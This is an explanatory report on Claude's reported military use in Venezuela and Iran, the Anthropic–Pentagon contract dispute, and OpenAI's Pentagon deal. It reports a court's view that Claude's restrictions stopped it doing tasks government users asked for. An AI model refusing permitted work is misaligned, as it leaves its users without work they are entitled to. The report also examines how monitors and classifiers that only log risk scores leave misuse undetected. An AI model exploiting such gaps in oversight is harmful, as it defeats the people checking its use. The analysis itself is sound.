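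The monitor would record a risk score for each prompt. If the scores were high, someone with access to them could investigate, but the work would continue in the meantime. If they were low, the only clue might be a sudden surge in similar requests. Anthropic looks for such patterns on its commercial service, but here it has neither the prompts nor the scores.

The integrator is better placed to notice, because its software assembled the records and it may be able to see the volume of requests or even their content. It has also agreed to Anthropic's policy. But it would have to decide that the project counted as mass surveillance and then confront an important customer about it. It might also have to tell Anthropic, depending on contracts that are mostly private, but some of what it knew might be classified.

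A supervisor, a lawyer or an inspector general inside the agency could learn of the project and stop it, but they would mainly ask whether it was legal. If the lawyers believed the agency could lawfully buy and analyze the location data, they might approve the project and see nothing to report. Anthropic wanted its own restriction partly because it thinks existing law doesn't deal adequately with this kind of AI-assisted surveillance.

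Anthropic would probably find out afterwards from a partner or a journalist, as it did with military operations in Venezuela and Iran. It could then ask the partner for an explanation, claim a breach of contract or decline to supply the next version of Claude, but none of these steps would switch off the copy the agency already had.

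## Venezuela and Iran: learning of a model's use after the fact

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. On February 28 the United States and Israel began a war on Iran, and a missile hit a girls' school on the first day. The US military reportedly used Claude inside Palantir's software in both operations. Anthropic could not read the prompts there, so it had to rely on other people to tell it how Claude was used.

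### The raid in Venezuela

In February, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reported that the military had used Claude in the raid through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Axios did not report what Claude did, so "used" could mean anything from summarizing intelligence weeks beforehand to helping direct troops during the operation.

Axios's main source for the article was an unnamed senior administration official, who said an Anthropic executive had contacted a Palantir executive to ask whether the raid involved Claude. The official thought the way the executive asked implied that Anthropic might disapprove, because there had been gunfire and casualties. Anthropic's spokesperson denied this, telling Axios that the company had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, and had not discussed it with industry partners outside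 "routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. An executive could have asked about the raid during a technical conversation. Anthropic might call that conversation routine, while someone at Palantir might have taken the question as a complaint.

The Pentagon gave its own version in the memorandum supporting the supply chain risk designation, where Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic's leadership had "questioned the use of their technology" during active military operations. Michael later explained that this referred to a comment an Anthropic executive made to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational support software. The US District Court for the Northern District of California described the episode in August without naming the executive, the company or the operation.

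It was very probably the same episode. The operation can't have been the war on Iran, which began on February 28, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before February 27 that the company had no objection to this use.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The military used Claude in the raid, through Palantir | Axios reported it, and Anthropic's spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied it |
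| An Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether the raid had involved Claude | An unnamed official said so, and Anthropic disputes it |
| An Anthropic executive made a comment to a Pentagon software vendor about Claude's use in an operation | Michael said so in a declaration to the court, but the record doesn't show what the executive's concern was |
| Anthropic told the Pentagon it had no objection to the use | Neither side disputes this in court |
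| Anthropic tried to stop the use | Michael identified no such attempt |

The executive may have doubted that Claude was reliable enough for the job, or that the job was legal or moral, but the court could not tell which. A warning about reliability would have been useful to the Pentagon, since a model that makes things up endangers the troops who rely on it.

Both sides also agreed that the usage policy allowed the use. Michael's memorandum describes it as "clearly permitted" under the terms in the prime contractor's contract. A raid by soldiers to seize a foreign leader crosses neither of Anthropic's two red lines. So the disagreement was about whether a supplier should ask about such use at all.

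The Pentagon had some reason to worry about the question, because a commander wouldn't want to learn during a raid that a supplier had doubts about it. The official told Axios that it was unworkable to negotiate individual uses with Anthropic, or to have Claude unexpectedly block some of them. But Anthropic had no way to interrupt the copy of Claude that the military was using, and the district court quotes Amodei's public statement of February 26 that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations". On the public evidence, an executive asked a question or made a remark that had no effect on the operation.

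The Pentagon's reaction makes it harder for any developer to learn how its model is used. A developer that can't see prompts can still ask its integrator, but here the Pentagon cited a remark to a contractor as a sign of hostility. Other suppliers have good reason to conclude that it is safer not to ask. The remark most likely reached the Pentagon through the vendor. If the official's account is right, Anthropic didn't know whether its model had been used in the raid.

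### Claude's place in Maven

On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hours later, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was using Claude in the attack on Iran. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the command used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. Olson writes that Claude was so deeply built into the Pentagon's systems that removing it would take months.

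The command accessed Claude through the Maven Smart System, the targeting and intelligence platform that Palantir builds under a $1.3 billion contract. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* lists six basic capabilities from Palantir's documentation, and generative AI is only one of them. The others include computer vision, which finds objects in images, and tools for managing targets and planning operations. A user can select a weapon system in Maven, order a strike and watch the results.

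Press accounts differ on how closely Claude was involved in choosing targets. Manson and Chang (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Doesn't Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*, report that Maven uses Claude and other AI tools to help generate "points of interest", help staff make decisions and speed up operations. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Claude and the other tools generate targets, rank them by strategic importance and help match weapons to them. A point of interest might just be a building that an analyst should look at, whereas a ranked target with an assigned weapon is nearly ready for a commander's approval. Neither article separates Claude's work from that of the other tools, and Anthropic can't do so from its own records.

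### The strike on the school in Minab

The missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), though other counts run as high as 175. The Next Web reports that Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and several news organizations concluded that the missile was probably an American-made Tomahawk. As of June, the Pentagon had not publicly accepted responsibility, although *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the Pentagon's own investigation had found the United States responsible.

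People suspected Claude early, partly because of timing. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that the reports about Venezuela and the public quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon had already drawn attention to military AI. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, blamed humans. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reported that a chatbot such as Claude had apparently not played a decisive role in choosing the target.

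The press has since pieced together several possible causes:

- The military probably relied on outdated targeting data while trying to hit a nearby Iranian base, according to a *New York Times* report that Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* summarizes. The school was not hard to find. It had been there for several years and had its own website, a Reuters investigation found, as Air Force Times reports.
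- Someone missed a note from an intelligence analyst identifying the building as a school, and the military's computer systems did not share data with one another. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* takes this from the *Los Angeles Times*.
- The Pentagon had cut the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and its personnel relied on Palantir's system, according to reports of an unreleased review in IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026).
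- Maven recommended the school as a target. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes this to Bloomberg.

These explanations can all be true at once. If an old database still listed the building as part of the base, Maven could have recommended it, and an officer in a hurry could have approved it without seeing the analyst's note.

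But even if Maven recommended the school, Claude may not have. The recommendation might have come from the old database entry, from software that analyzes images, from Claude's summary of some reports, or from several of these. Claude could also have contributed without making an error, for example by accurately summarizing a file that was ten years out of date.

### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon's inquiry is the most likely way for the public to learn which tools handled the site. Air Force Times reports that more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on March 12 whether it had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, and that 46 Senate Democrats had sent a similar request days earlier.

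An independent investigation began in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. The military delayed a related intelligence review, according to *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, a CNN report in The Jerusalem Post. By July 13, lawmakers were publicly demanding the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defense bill would limit Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the investigation, according to a press release from Amnesty International USA.

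O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had still not published the findings on November 26, nearly nine months after the strike. Even if published, the findings might not establish Claude's role. Investigators could trace the error to Maven, or to the data in it, without naming the model that processed the data. They might also keep the technical details secret, in which case Anthropic's uncleared staff would learn no more than the public.

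### Amodei's answer

In June, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude had played a role in the strike. "We don't know exactly how these models were used," Amodei said, explaining that Anthropic did not have access. He called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen", but said that the use had not violated the company's policies. He thought the military had obeyed the principle Anthropic had established, that a human makes the final decision.

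The Next Web objects that these statements are hard to reconcile, since someone who doesn't know how a model was used can't know whether its users obeyed a rule. Amodei could not have known, but he still had some grounds for his belief. Maven is designed so that a user orders the strike, and the published reports describe people approving a bad target, not a weapon choosing its own. David Petraeus, a retired general, also said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but both men were giving opinions about an operation that the Pentagon had not yet explained.

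Amnesty International USA quotes Amodei as saying, more firmly, that "a human made that final call, not Claude". On that basis, he said, the strike did not cross Anthropic's red lines whether or not the military had used Claude. If the military did keep a human in charge, this is a fair reading of the policy. Anthropic's red line on weapons concerns who decides to attack, so even a bad decision by a human complies with it, such as an officer approving a strike on a school because of an old map entry.

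Amodei also told Chang that the strike showed why human control is so important. The strike is an odd example, because by his own account a human made the decision and the missile still hit the school. The ban may prevent other disasters, such as a malfunctioning weapon attacking a crowd before anyone can intervene, but it offers much less protection when the people in charge have bad information or too little time to check it.

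In a campaign of this size, people could have too little time to review each strike properly. Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by April 6. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, told Manson and Chang that the process could become so fast that human approval is little more than a "rubber stamp". Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, unintentionally gave this worry some support in an October television interview. Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* that, according to Sankar, planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and one person can now do it in four hours. If those 50 people worked 40-hour weeks, the work per strike has fallen from about four hours to about 14 seconds. Other staff may review each strike separately,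 so this doesn't show that anyone approved the school as a target in 14 seconds, but even a very brief decision can satisfy a rule that a human must decide.

Anthropic could write a stricter rule, such as a minimum review time or a fresh check on whether a building is in civilian use, but that would increase its need for records it can't see. In the interview, Amodei said that "you basically have to leave policy in the hands of the military decision makers" and did not ask for more control. He also supported making the US military more effective, arguing that strength deters wars.

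### Palantir as a source of information

Palantir is better placed than Anthropic to say what Claude did. If Maven's logs are complete, people with access to them could check whether anyone queried Claude about the site in Minab, which documents the software sent with the prompt, and whether the answer contributed to the recommendation. They could then compare Claude's output with the old data and the analyst's note.

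But the Pentagon owns most of these records, and Palantir probably couldn't show them to Anthropic without permission. Palantir also has its own reputation to protect. In the October interview, Sankar described targeting as a process and rejected the idea that AI picks the targets, saying "That's not what's happening." His account may well be true of the final decision, but it doesn't identify which component of Maven suggested the school.

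After the Venezuela episode, Anthropic had reason to hesitate before asking Palantir about Minab. Hegseth had also announced on February 27 that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. A court later blocked that order, but a contractor that depends on the Pentagon might still have thought it unwise to discuss a sensitive inquiry with a company the Pentagon was trying to exclude. Nothing public shows whether Anthropic asked, or whether the companies' contract would have required Palantir to answer.

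Reporters have therefore been the main public source on both operations. They found officials willing to talk, which Anthropic could hardly have done without adding to the accusation that it was trying to supervise the military. However, their sources are mostly anonymous, and some have an interest in shifting blame from the Pentagon to the software, or from the software to the officers who used it. Reporters have also revealed much more about Maven than about Claude.

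Sankar told the same interviewer that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no effect on operations. He said it now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) such as Nvidia's Nemotron. The people who build applications on the platform choose which model to use. If one of those applications contributes to another strike like the one in Minab, investigators will first have to find out which developer's model it was using that day.

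## The "any lawful use" clause: the failed talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic says the Pentagon did not at first object to the two bans in its military usage policy, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In September 2025 the department asked for new terms, and the two sides negotiated until early March 2026 without reaching a deal. Their emails became public on June 30 through Anthropic's lawsuit in California. The Next Web concluded from the emails that the dispute was more about who decides how the military uses Claude than about access to it.

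### The demand over GenAI.mil

The dispute began when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon then told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". The contractors mattered because most military users got Claude through companies such as Palantir. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two bans.

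On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general policy. His memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, has a section on responsible AI subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In it he ordered an "any lawful use" provision for every contract through which the department buys AI services. (Officials also said "all lawful uses" and "all lawful purposes", apparently meaning the same thing.)

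The memorandum probably left Under Secretary Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, with less room to compromise. Any exception for Anthropic would contradict the Secretary's written instruction, and other suppliers could ask for the same exception. Axios reported in February that the Pentagon was pressing four developers to accept the "any lawful use" standard even for weapons development, intelligence collection and battlefield operations.

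### Exceptions by telephone

A conversation early in the talks became part of the government's case against Anthropic. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reports that in early December Michael asked Dario Amodei whether Anthropic would refuse, because of its ban on autonomous weapons, to let Claude help stop hypersonic missiles if they were heading for the United States. People familiar with the administration said Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack.

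Michael gave a similar account in a court declaration and dated the meeting to December 4. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the department it "would have to call Anthropic in real time" to get an exception to a red line. Anthropic's spokesman called the accusation "patently false" and told Albergotti that every draft the company proposed would have allowed missile defense.

Michael has since said that 15 witnesses heard Amodei say he would consider an exception for an incoming missile attack. This is a weaker claim than saying Amodei would require a phone call during an attack. Amodei may have spoken loosely about unforeseen cases, and Anthropic may also have included missile defense in its drafts. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

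Even if Michael's account is right, a commander could have used the same copy of Claude without making the call. Skipping the call might have put a contractor in breach of its agreement with Anthropic. But nobody should have to think about a supplier's contract while missiles are in the air, so the Pentagon had good reason to reject such an arrangement.

Granting exceptions on request would also have given Anthropic some visibility, because each request would have revealed what the military was doing. A security officer would regard that as a leak. Exceptions written into the contract in advance avoid both problems, although they can't cover situations that nobody foresaw.

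### The emails and the ultimatum

Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft language from December 4 to March 4. On January 15 Amodei explained the proposed limits in detail. He wrote that they came from Anthropic's understanding of its models, including their "edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company wasn't second-guessing the military's expertise. In another email, Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its principle of "all lawful use cases". Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred.

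By mid-February the negotiators were also arguing through the press. On February 15, as Axios reported that the Pentagon might cut Anthropic off, Amodei wrote to Michael that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language". The email appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026).

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other vendors that would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was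 a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

The Pentagon sent what it called its final offer on the night of February 25. Anthropic replied that the new wording made "virtually no progress" on either red line, according to Axios' *Anthropic says Pentagon's "final offer" is unacceptable* (2026). In a public statement the next day, Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms, but he defended partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine and conceded that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical" one day. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make such systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

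Bulk data about Americans seems to have been the last obstacle to a deal. Briefly's *Inside Anthropic's Killer-Robot Dispute With the Pentagon* quotes a press account saying that Anthropic learned on Friday afternoon that the Pentagon still wanted to use Claude to analyze it, which could include people's search histories, movements and credit card transactions. According to Coinlive, Amodei wrote in an internal memo that the Pentagon had proposed deleting a clause on acquiring and analyzing data in bulk.

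| Issue | What the Pentagon wanted | What Anthropic offered |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | All lawful uses, including by contractors | Most restrictions removed, two kept |
| Autonomous weapons | Any use the law allows | A ban on lethal autonomous warfare, with missile defense and similar uses permitted |
| Data about Americans | No separate limit on analyzing bulk data, by Anthropic's account | A ban on mass surveillance, including a clause on bulk data |
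| Flexibility | Phrases such as "as appropriate" in the limits, by the press account | Specific exceptions in the contract |
| If talks failed | A supply chain risk designation or compulsion | Help with moving to another supplier |

The table's account of the Pentagon's position on bulk data comes mostly from Anthropic's side. A Pentagon official told Albergotti that the dispute had "nothing to do with surveillance and autonomous weapons being used". The department's resistance to the bulk-data clause doesn't prove that it planned to spy on Americans, since it objected to any limit set by a supplier. But if it had no interest in such data, it would have lost little in practice by keeping the clause.

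President Trump issued his order against Anthropic at 3:47 p.m. that Friday, more than an hour before the deadline. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted the "any lawful use" language within hours of the deal's collapse. Michael still kept negotiating with Anthropic. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote that "we are very close here".

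### What "lawful" brings in

A contract that permits any lawful use leaves the limits to the Constitution, statutes, executive orders and the Pentagon's own directives. For autonomous weapons, the main document is Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The Pentagon must also test these weapons realistically, and senior officials must approve most of them before development and again before use in the field. Whoever holds Michael's post is one of the three officials who approve development.

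The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. An officer might exercise "appropriate" judgment by choosing when and where to switch on a weapon that then finds its own targets. Certain defensive systems, such as supervised ones that protect a ship or base from a sudden missile attack, do not need the senior review, and the Deputy Secretary can waive it for other weapons if the military need is urgent. The directive is department policy, so the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress. A fully autonomous weapon that ran on Claude and passed review could therefore be a lawful use, though Anthropic's clause would forbid it.

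The law on surveillance is more complicated because the rules depend on where the data come from. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, so the government usually needs a warrant to read someone's private messages. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court also required a warrant to get a week or more of location records from a phone company. However, the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, told a senator's office in 2021 that it did not think this ruling required a warrant to buy location data on the open market.

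For foreign intelligence, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires agencies to get an order from a special court before they wiretap people in the United States. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, set up a looser process for targeting foreigners abroad, and it also captures messages from Americans who communicate with them. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs much of the intelligence work outside that act, especially overseas. It allows agencies to collect information about Americans only in certain categories and under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. One category is publicly available information, which the Pentagon's manual for its intelligence agencies says includes information that anyone can buy.

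In 2024 the House passed a bill to close this gap by stopping agencies from buying certain personal data without a court order, but the Senate did not pass it. The intelligence agencies adopted guidelines for sensitive purchased data the same year, but they largely apply these rules to themselves. In a brief supporting Anthropic, the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) argue that existing law doesn't adequately protect people in the United States when the government applies AI to its huge collections of data.

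In the earlier example, an analyst wants to profile 50,000 people in an American city. Ranking them by how likely they are to protest might well be illegal, because the Privacy Act of 1974 restricts federal records about how people exercise their First Amendment rights. If the analyst ranked them by their contacts with a foreign country instead, the agency's lawyers might approve. Anthropic's ban would cover both projects, but an "any lawful use" clause might stop only the first.

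The public may also not know what government lawyers consider lawful. From 2006 the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk with the approval of the special intelligence court. The public learned this in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked documents about the program. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the statute the government relied on had never authorized it. Before that ruling, officials could have said in good faith that they were using the records lawfully.

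### The case against a developer's limits

Michael has argued that the government, not individual technology companies, should have the final say over how the military uses AI, according to a source in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or withhold money, but neither can replace Anthropic's chief executive. This argument applies whether or not Anthropic's particular limits are sensible. Someone who likes those limits might object, for instance, if a developer with valuable business in China forbade the use of its model in a war over Taiwan.

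The Pentagon also objected on practical grounds. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* reports that officials saw too many gray areas in Anthropic's terms. For example, a system that shoots down missiles might later need to stop explosive boats with people aboard, and the crew would have to decide whether the missile-defense exception still applied. If their software used several developers' models, they might also have to remember several definitions of an autonomous weapon. An official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception."

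A developer can also train its values into a model, so a commander can't be sure that the model itself won't enforce a contractual limit by refusing a task. The D.C. Circuit gave this worry its most authoritative support in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The judges wrote that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In their view, a dispute over an overseas operation left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended". Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The best-documented refusals, at the CDC, involved commercial Claude, not Claude Gov.

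Anthropic answered that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else. That did not settle the matter, because switching would have meant using weaker models for specialized government work, where a senior official told Axios in February that competing models "are just behind." The Pentagon had let itself become dependent on a product that was hard to replace, which gave Anthropic more power over it.

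### The case for them

Anthropic's main argument about weapons was that Claude, which it trains and tests, makes too many mistakes to choose targets without human supervision. Suppliers often set limits of this kind. A tire manufacturer, for example, specifies a maximum speed, and few drivers would see that as an attempt to control the car. The Pentagon knows more about combat, but Anthropic has seen how its models fail across a vast range of tasks.

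This reasoning supports a ban only until the models improve, as Amodei more or less conceded. Much of the risk from an unreliable weapon falls on people who were never asked, such as civilians near a target or soldiers whom the weapon mistakes for the enemy. This weakens a possible objection that the reasoning supports only a warning, because an informed buyer can decide to accept the risk.

The argument about surveillance is different, because Claude might do the job too well. Existing law developed when watching people took a lot of labor. An agency could buy location records for a whole city, but it didn't have enough analysts to read every resident's file. Amodei worries that AI can combine scattered, individually harmless records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. The law may permit every step because lawmakers never imagined that anyone could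 carry out all of them at once.

Albergotti cites a Lawfare article that criticizes both sides, arguing that Congress should fix the law and that a defense secretary and a chief executive shouldn't set these rules by haggling. That is probably right. A developer's limit is a poor substitute for a statute because it binds only that company's customers, and the company can drop it at any time. But Congress had not acted, and Anthropic still had to decide what it was willing to sell.

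### A promise that the developer can't check

Even if the Pentagon had accepted both of Anthropic's clauses, Anthropic would have had to take the department's word that it was obeying them. The Americans protected by the surveillance clause would have known even less about whether the department was complying.

If an official expects one contract breach in 50 to come to light, the penalty has to be more than 50 times the benefit of the breach to deter it on its own. Contract law is unlikely to provide a penalty that large. Anthropic would find it hard to put a dollar figure on its loss from the secret profiling of strangers, and courts that hear federal contract disputes mostly award money instead of ordering an agency to stop.

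Anthropic might not be free to stop work. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that standard defense contracts require a contractor to keep performing during a dispute. A company that stops may itself be in breach, and stopping can damage the performance record that agencies consult before awarding new contracts. These rules might not apply to Anthropic's 2025 agreement, because the Pentagon often buys prototypes under more flexible terms. But a developer that wants the right to suspend service over a suspected breach should negotiate it in advance.

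The government has far more ways to get out of a contract than a developer does. Anthropic's appeal lists several, including canceling a contract simply because doing so is in the government's interest, ordering work to stop, and negotiating a subcontractor's removal. Anthropic cited these powers to argue that the Pentagon didn't need to designate it a supply chain risk. They would also give the government a much stronger position in a dispute over a breach.

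The people under surveillance would have an even harder time in court, because they did not sign the contract and would first need to show that the surveillance affected them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was certain or nearly certain to intercept their messages.

Even a developer with good evidence of misuse might not be able to use it in court. The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court considered how the privilege affects defense contracts in *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a canceled stealth aircraft. The contractors blamed the government for not sharing what it knew about stealth technology, but a court couldn't examine that defense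 without exposing secrets. The justices held that in such a case neither side should get relief. A developer alleging misuse on a classified network could easily be left without relief too.

A written limit can still affect people inside the government who do see what is happening. Under an "any lawful use" clause, an agency lawyer reviewing the 50,000 profiles only has to ask whether they are legal. If the contract also bans analyzing bulk data about Americans, the lawyer must ask whether the profiles violate that ban, and the answer doesn't depend on a disputed reading of the Fourth Amendment. An uneasy analyst can point to the ban without accusing a superior of a crime. An inspector general can audit against it, and an engineer at Palantir can cite it when a customer asks for a new feature.

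This works only if these people know the limit exists and its wording is clear enough for them to apply. A ban on bulk analysis is easier to apply than a ban on "mass surveillance", because a database manager can see how many people's records a program reads. A phrase such as "as appropriate" would undo most of the benefit, because the person who wants the project could also decide what is appropriate.

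A written limit also means that a government has to ask the developer to remove it. By Anthropic's account, it knew the Pentagon wanted freedom to analyze bulk data because the Pentagon asked to delete the clause restricting that analysis. If the contract had allowed "any lawful use" from the start, the department could have begun such work without telling the company.

The Pentagon was willing to give up a lot to keep the two restrictions out of the contract, even though Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. This suggests that the department thought they mattered. It may have expected its own lawyers and officers to obey them even if no outsider was watching. It may also have cared more about the precedent, since giving in to Anthropic would have encouraged other suppliers to make demands.

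### Similar language for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a similar clause for civilian contracts in early 2026. According to Cloud Publica, a website that campaigned against it, the clause would give the government an irrevocable license to use AI for "any lawful government purpose" and would override any conflicting contractor terms. After industry objections, GSA extended the comment period from March 20 to April 3 and postponed the clause to a later update of its standard contract terms, so it was not yet binding.

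The clause would affect civilian agencies differently, because many of them use AI on ordinary commercial clouds. A developer there may be able to detect that an agency is profiling thousands of people, and may have the technical means to cut off the agency's access. Under the proposed terms, the developer could lose the contractual right to cut off access if the profiling was legal.

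## OpenAI's 2026 agreement: its own safeguards and cleared staff

On February 27, 2026, hours after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. The agreement permits "all lawful purposes", the standard Anthropic had refused. OpenAI says it can still enforce its red lines because it will run its own safeguards inside the network and have security-cleared staff there. If these measures work, OpenAI will be able to see and stop far more than Anthropic could with Claude Gov.

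### A rushed deal and a quick amendment

According to *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, the two sides began negotiating on a Wednesday and signed that Friday. The next day, OpenAI published excerpts of the agreement and three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" systems that score citizens.

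Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted OpenAI. Tillipman's *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". On March 2 OpenAI published two more clauses on surveillance. The parties had reportedly not formally signed them by the next morning, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026).

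OpenAI has not released the whole contract. Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national security work for government, told a user on X, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) quotes Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, as saying that only releasing the contract would clear up the doubts. Lawyers have therefore had to work from a few published paragraphs, and an unpublished definition could change the meaning of any of those paragraphs.

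### Cloud-only deployment and autonomous weapons

In a cloud-only deployment, the model's weights stay on servers and every request goes to those servers. OpenAI can, in principle, put a classifier in front of the model and update it once for all users. But OpenAI has not published whose cloud it uses, who administers the servers or who holds the logs. The Pentagon owns what its users enter in a cloud service, so OpenAI would need a contractual right to keep or read those records.

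OpenAI also argues that the cloud-only rule keeps its models out of fully autonomous weapons, which it says would require edge deployment. This is true of some weapons. A drone flying where an enemy is jamming radio signals can't rely on a distant server, so it has to run its software on board.

However, the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon depends on whether a person has to act after switching it on, not on where the computer is. Suppose a model in the cloud examines images from a surveillance aircraft and picks out a parked truck. Other software then sends the truck's coordinates to a missile launcher, which fires without human approval. The missile doesn't need a language model on board, and a ten-second delay doesn't matter because the truck is parked. A defensive gun on a base could even be connected to the server by cable.

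The cloud-only rule therefore excludes only some autonomous weapons. thezvi reports that Anthropic thought a similar rule wouldn't matter, because its model would always be in the cloud anyway. The rule also doesn't cover the open-weight models OpenAI has published, which anyone can run on a device. It has no effect on a more likely use of a large model, which is to suggest targets for officers to approve.

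### The safety stack

OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack and will not supply models without safety training. Altman told employees on February 27 that if the model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply. He also said that OpenAI would decide which models to deploy and where, according to *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026).

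Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law, thinks the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection on paper, because it could block a forbidden use as it happens. A contractor usually gets legal remedies months or years later.

OpenAI says it will be "running and updating classifiers", but it hasn't said whether they can block an answer or only record a score, as the monitor on Claude Gov does. It also hasn't said whether its staff may read a flagged prompt, or whether the Pentagon must approve each update. Some of this may have been undecided when OpenAI announced the deal. Connie LaRossa, its US national security policy lead, said on March 4 that the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* reports that the parties planned to settle questions about technical safeguards during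 a three-month implementation period.

Tillipman asks which provision would prevail if the safety stack blocked a lawful use. In his January memorandum, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which suggests how the Pentagon would answer. Tillipman thinks this wording can reasonably be read to cover technical safeguards as well as contract terms.

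Altman told employees on March 3 that "you do not get to make operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*. He hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. OpenAI may therefore be able to block a use only while its models are better than the alternatives.

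OpenAI also claims that its deployment will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". OpenAI is independent of the Pentagon, but it earns money from the contract and has not announced any role for an outside auditor.

OpenAI would also need to know what happens outside the model. A classifier might detect that an answer ranks three buildings as targets, but not whether a colonel then studied the list for ten minutes or a program sent it straight to a launcher. To verify that a human made the decision, OpenAI would need records from the targeting system, and it hasn't said that it gets them.

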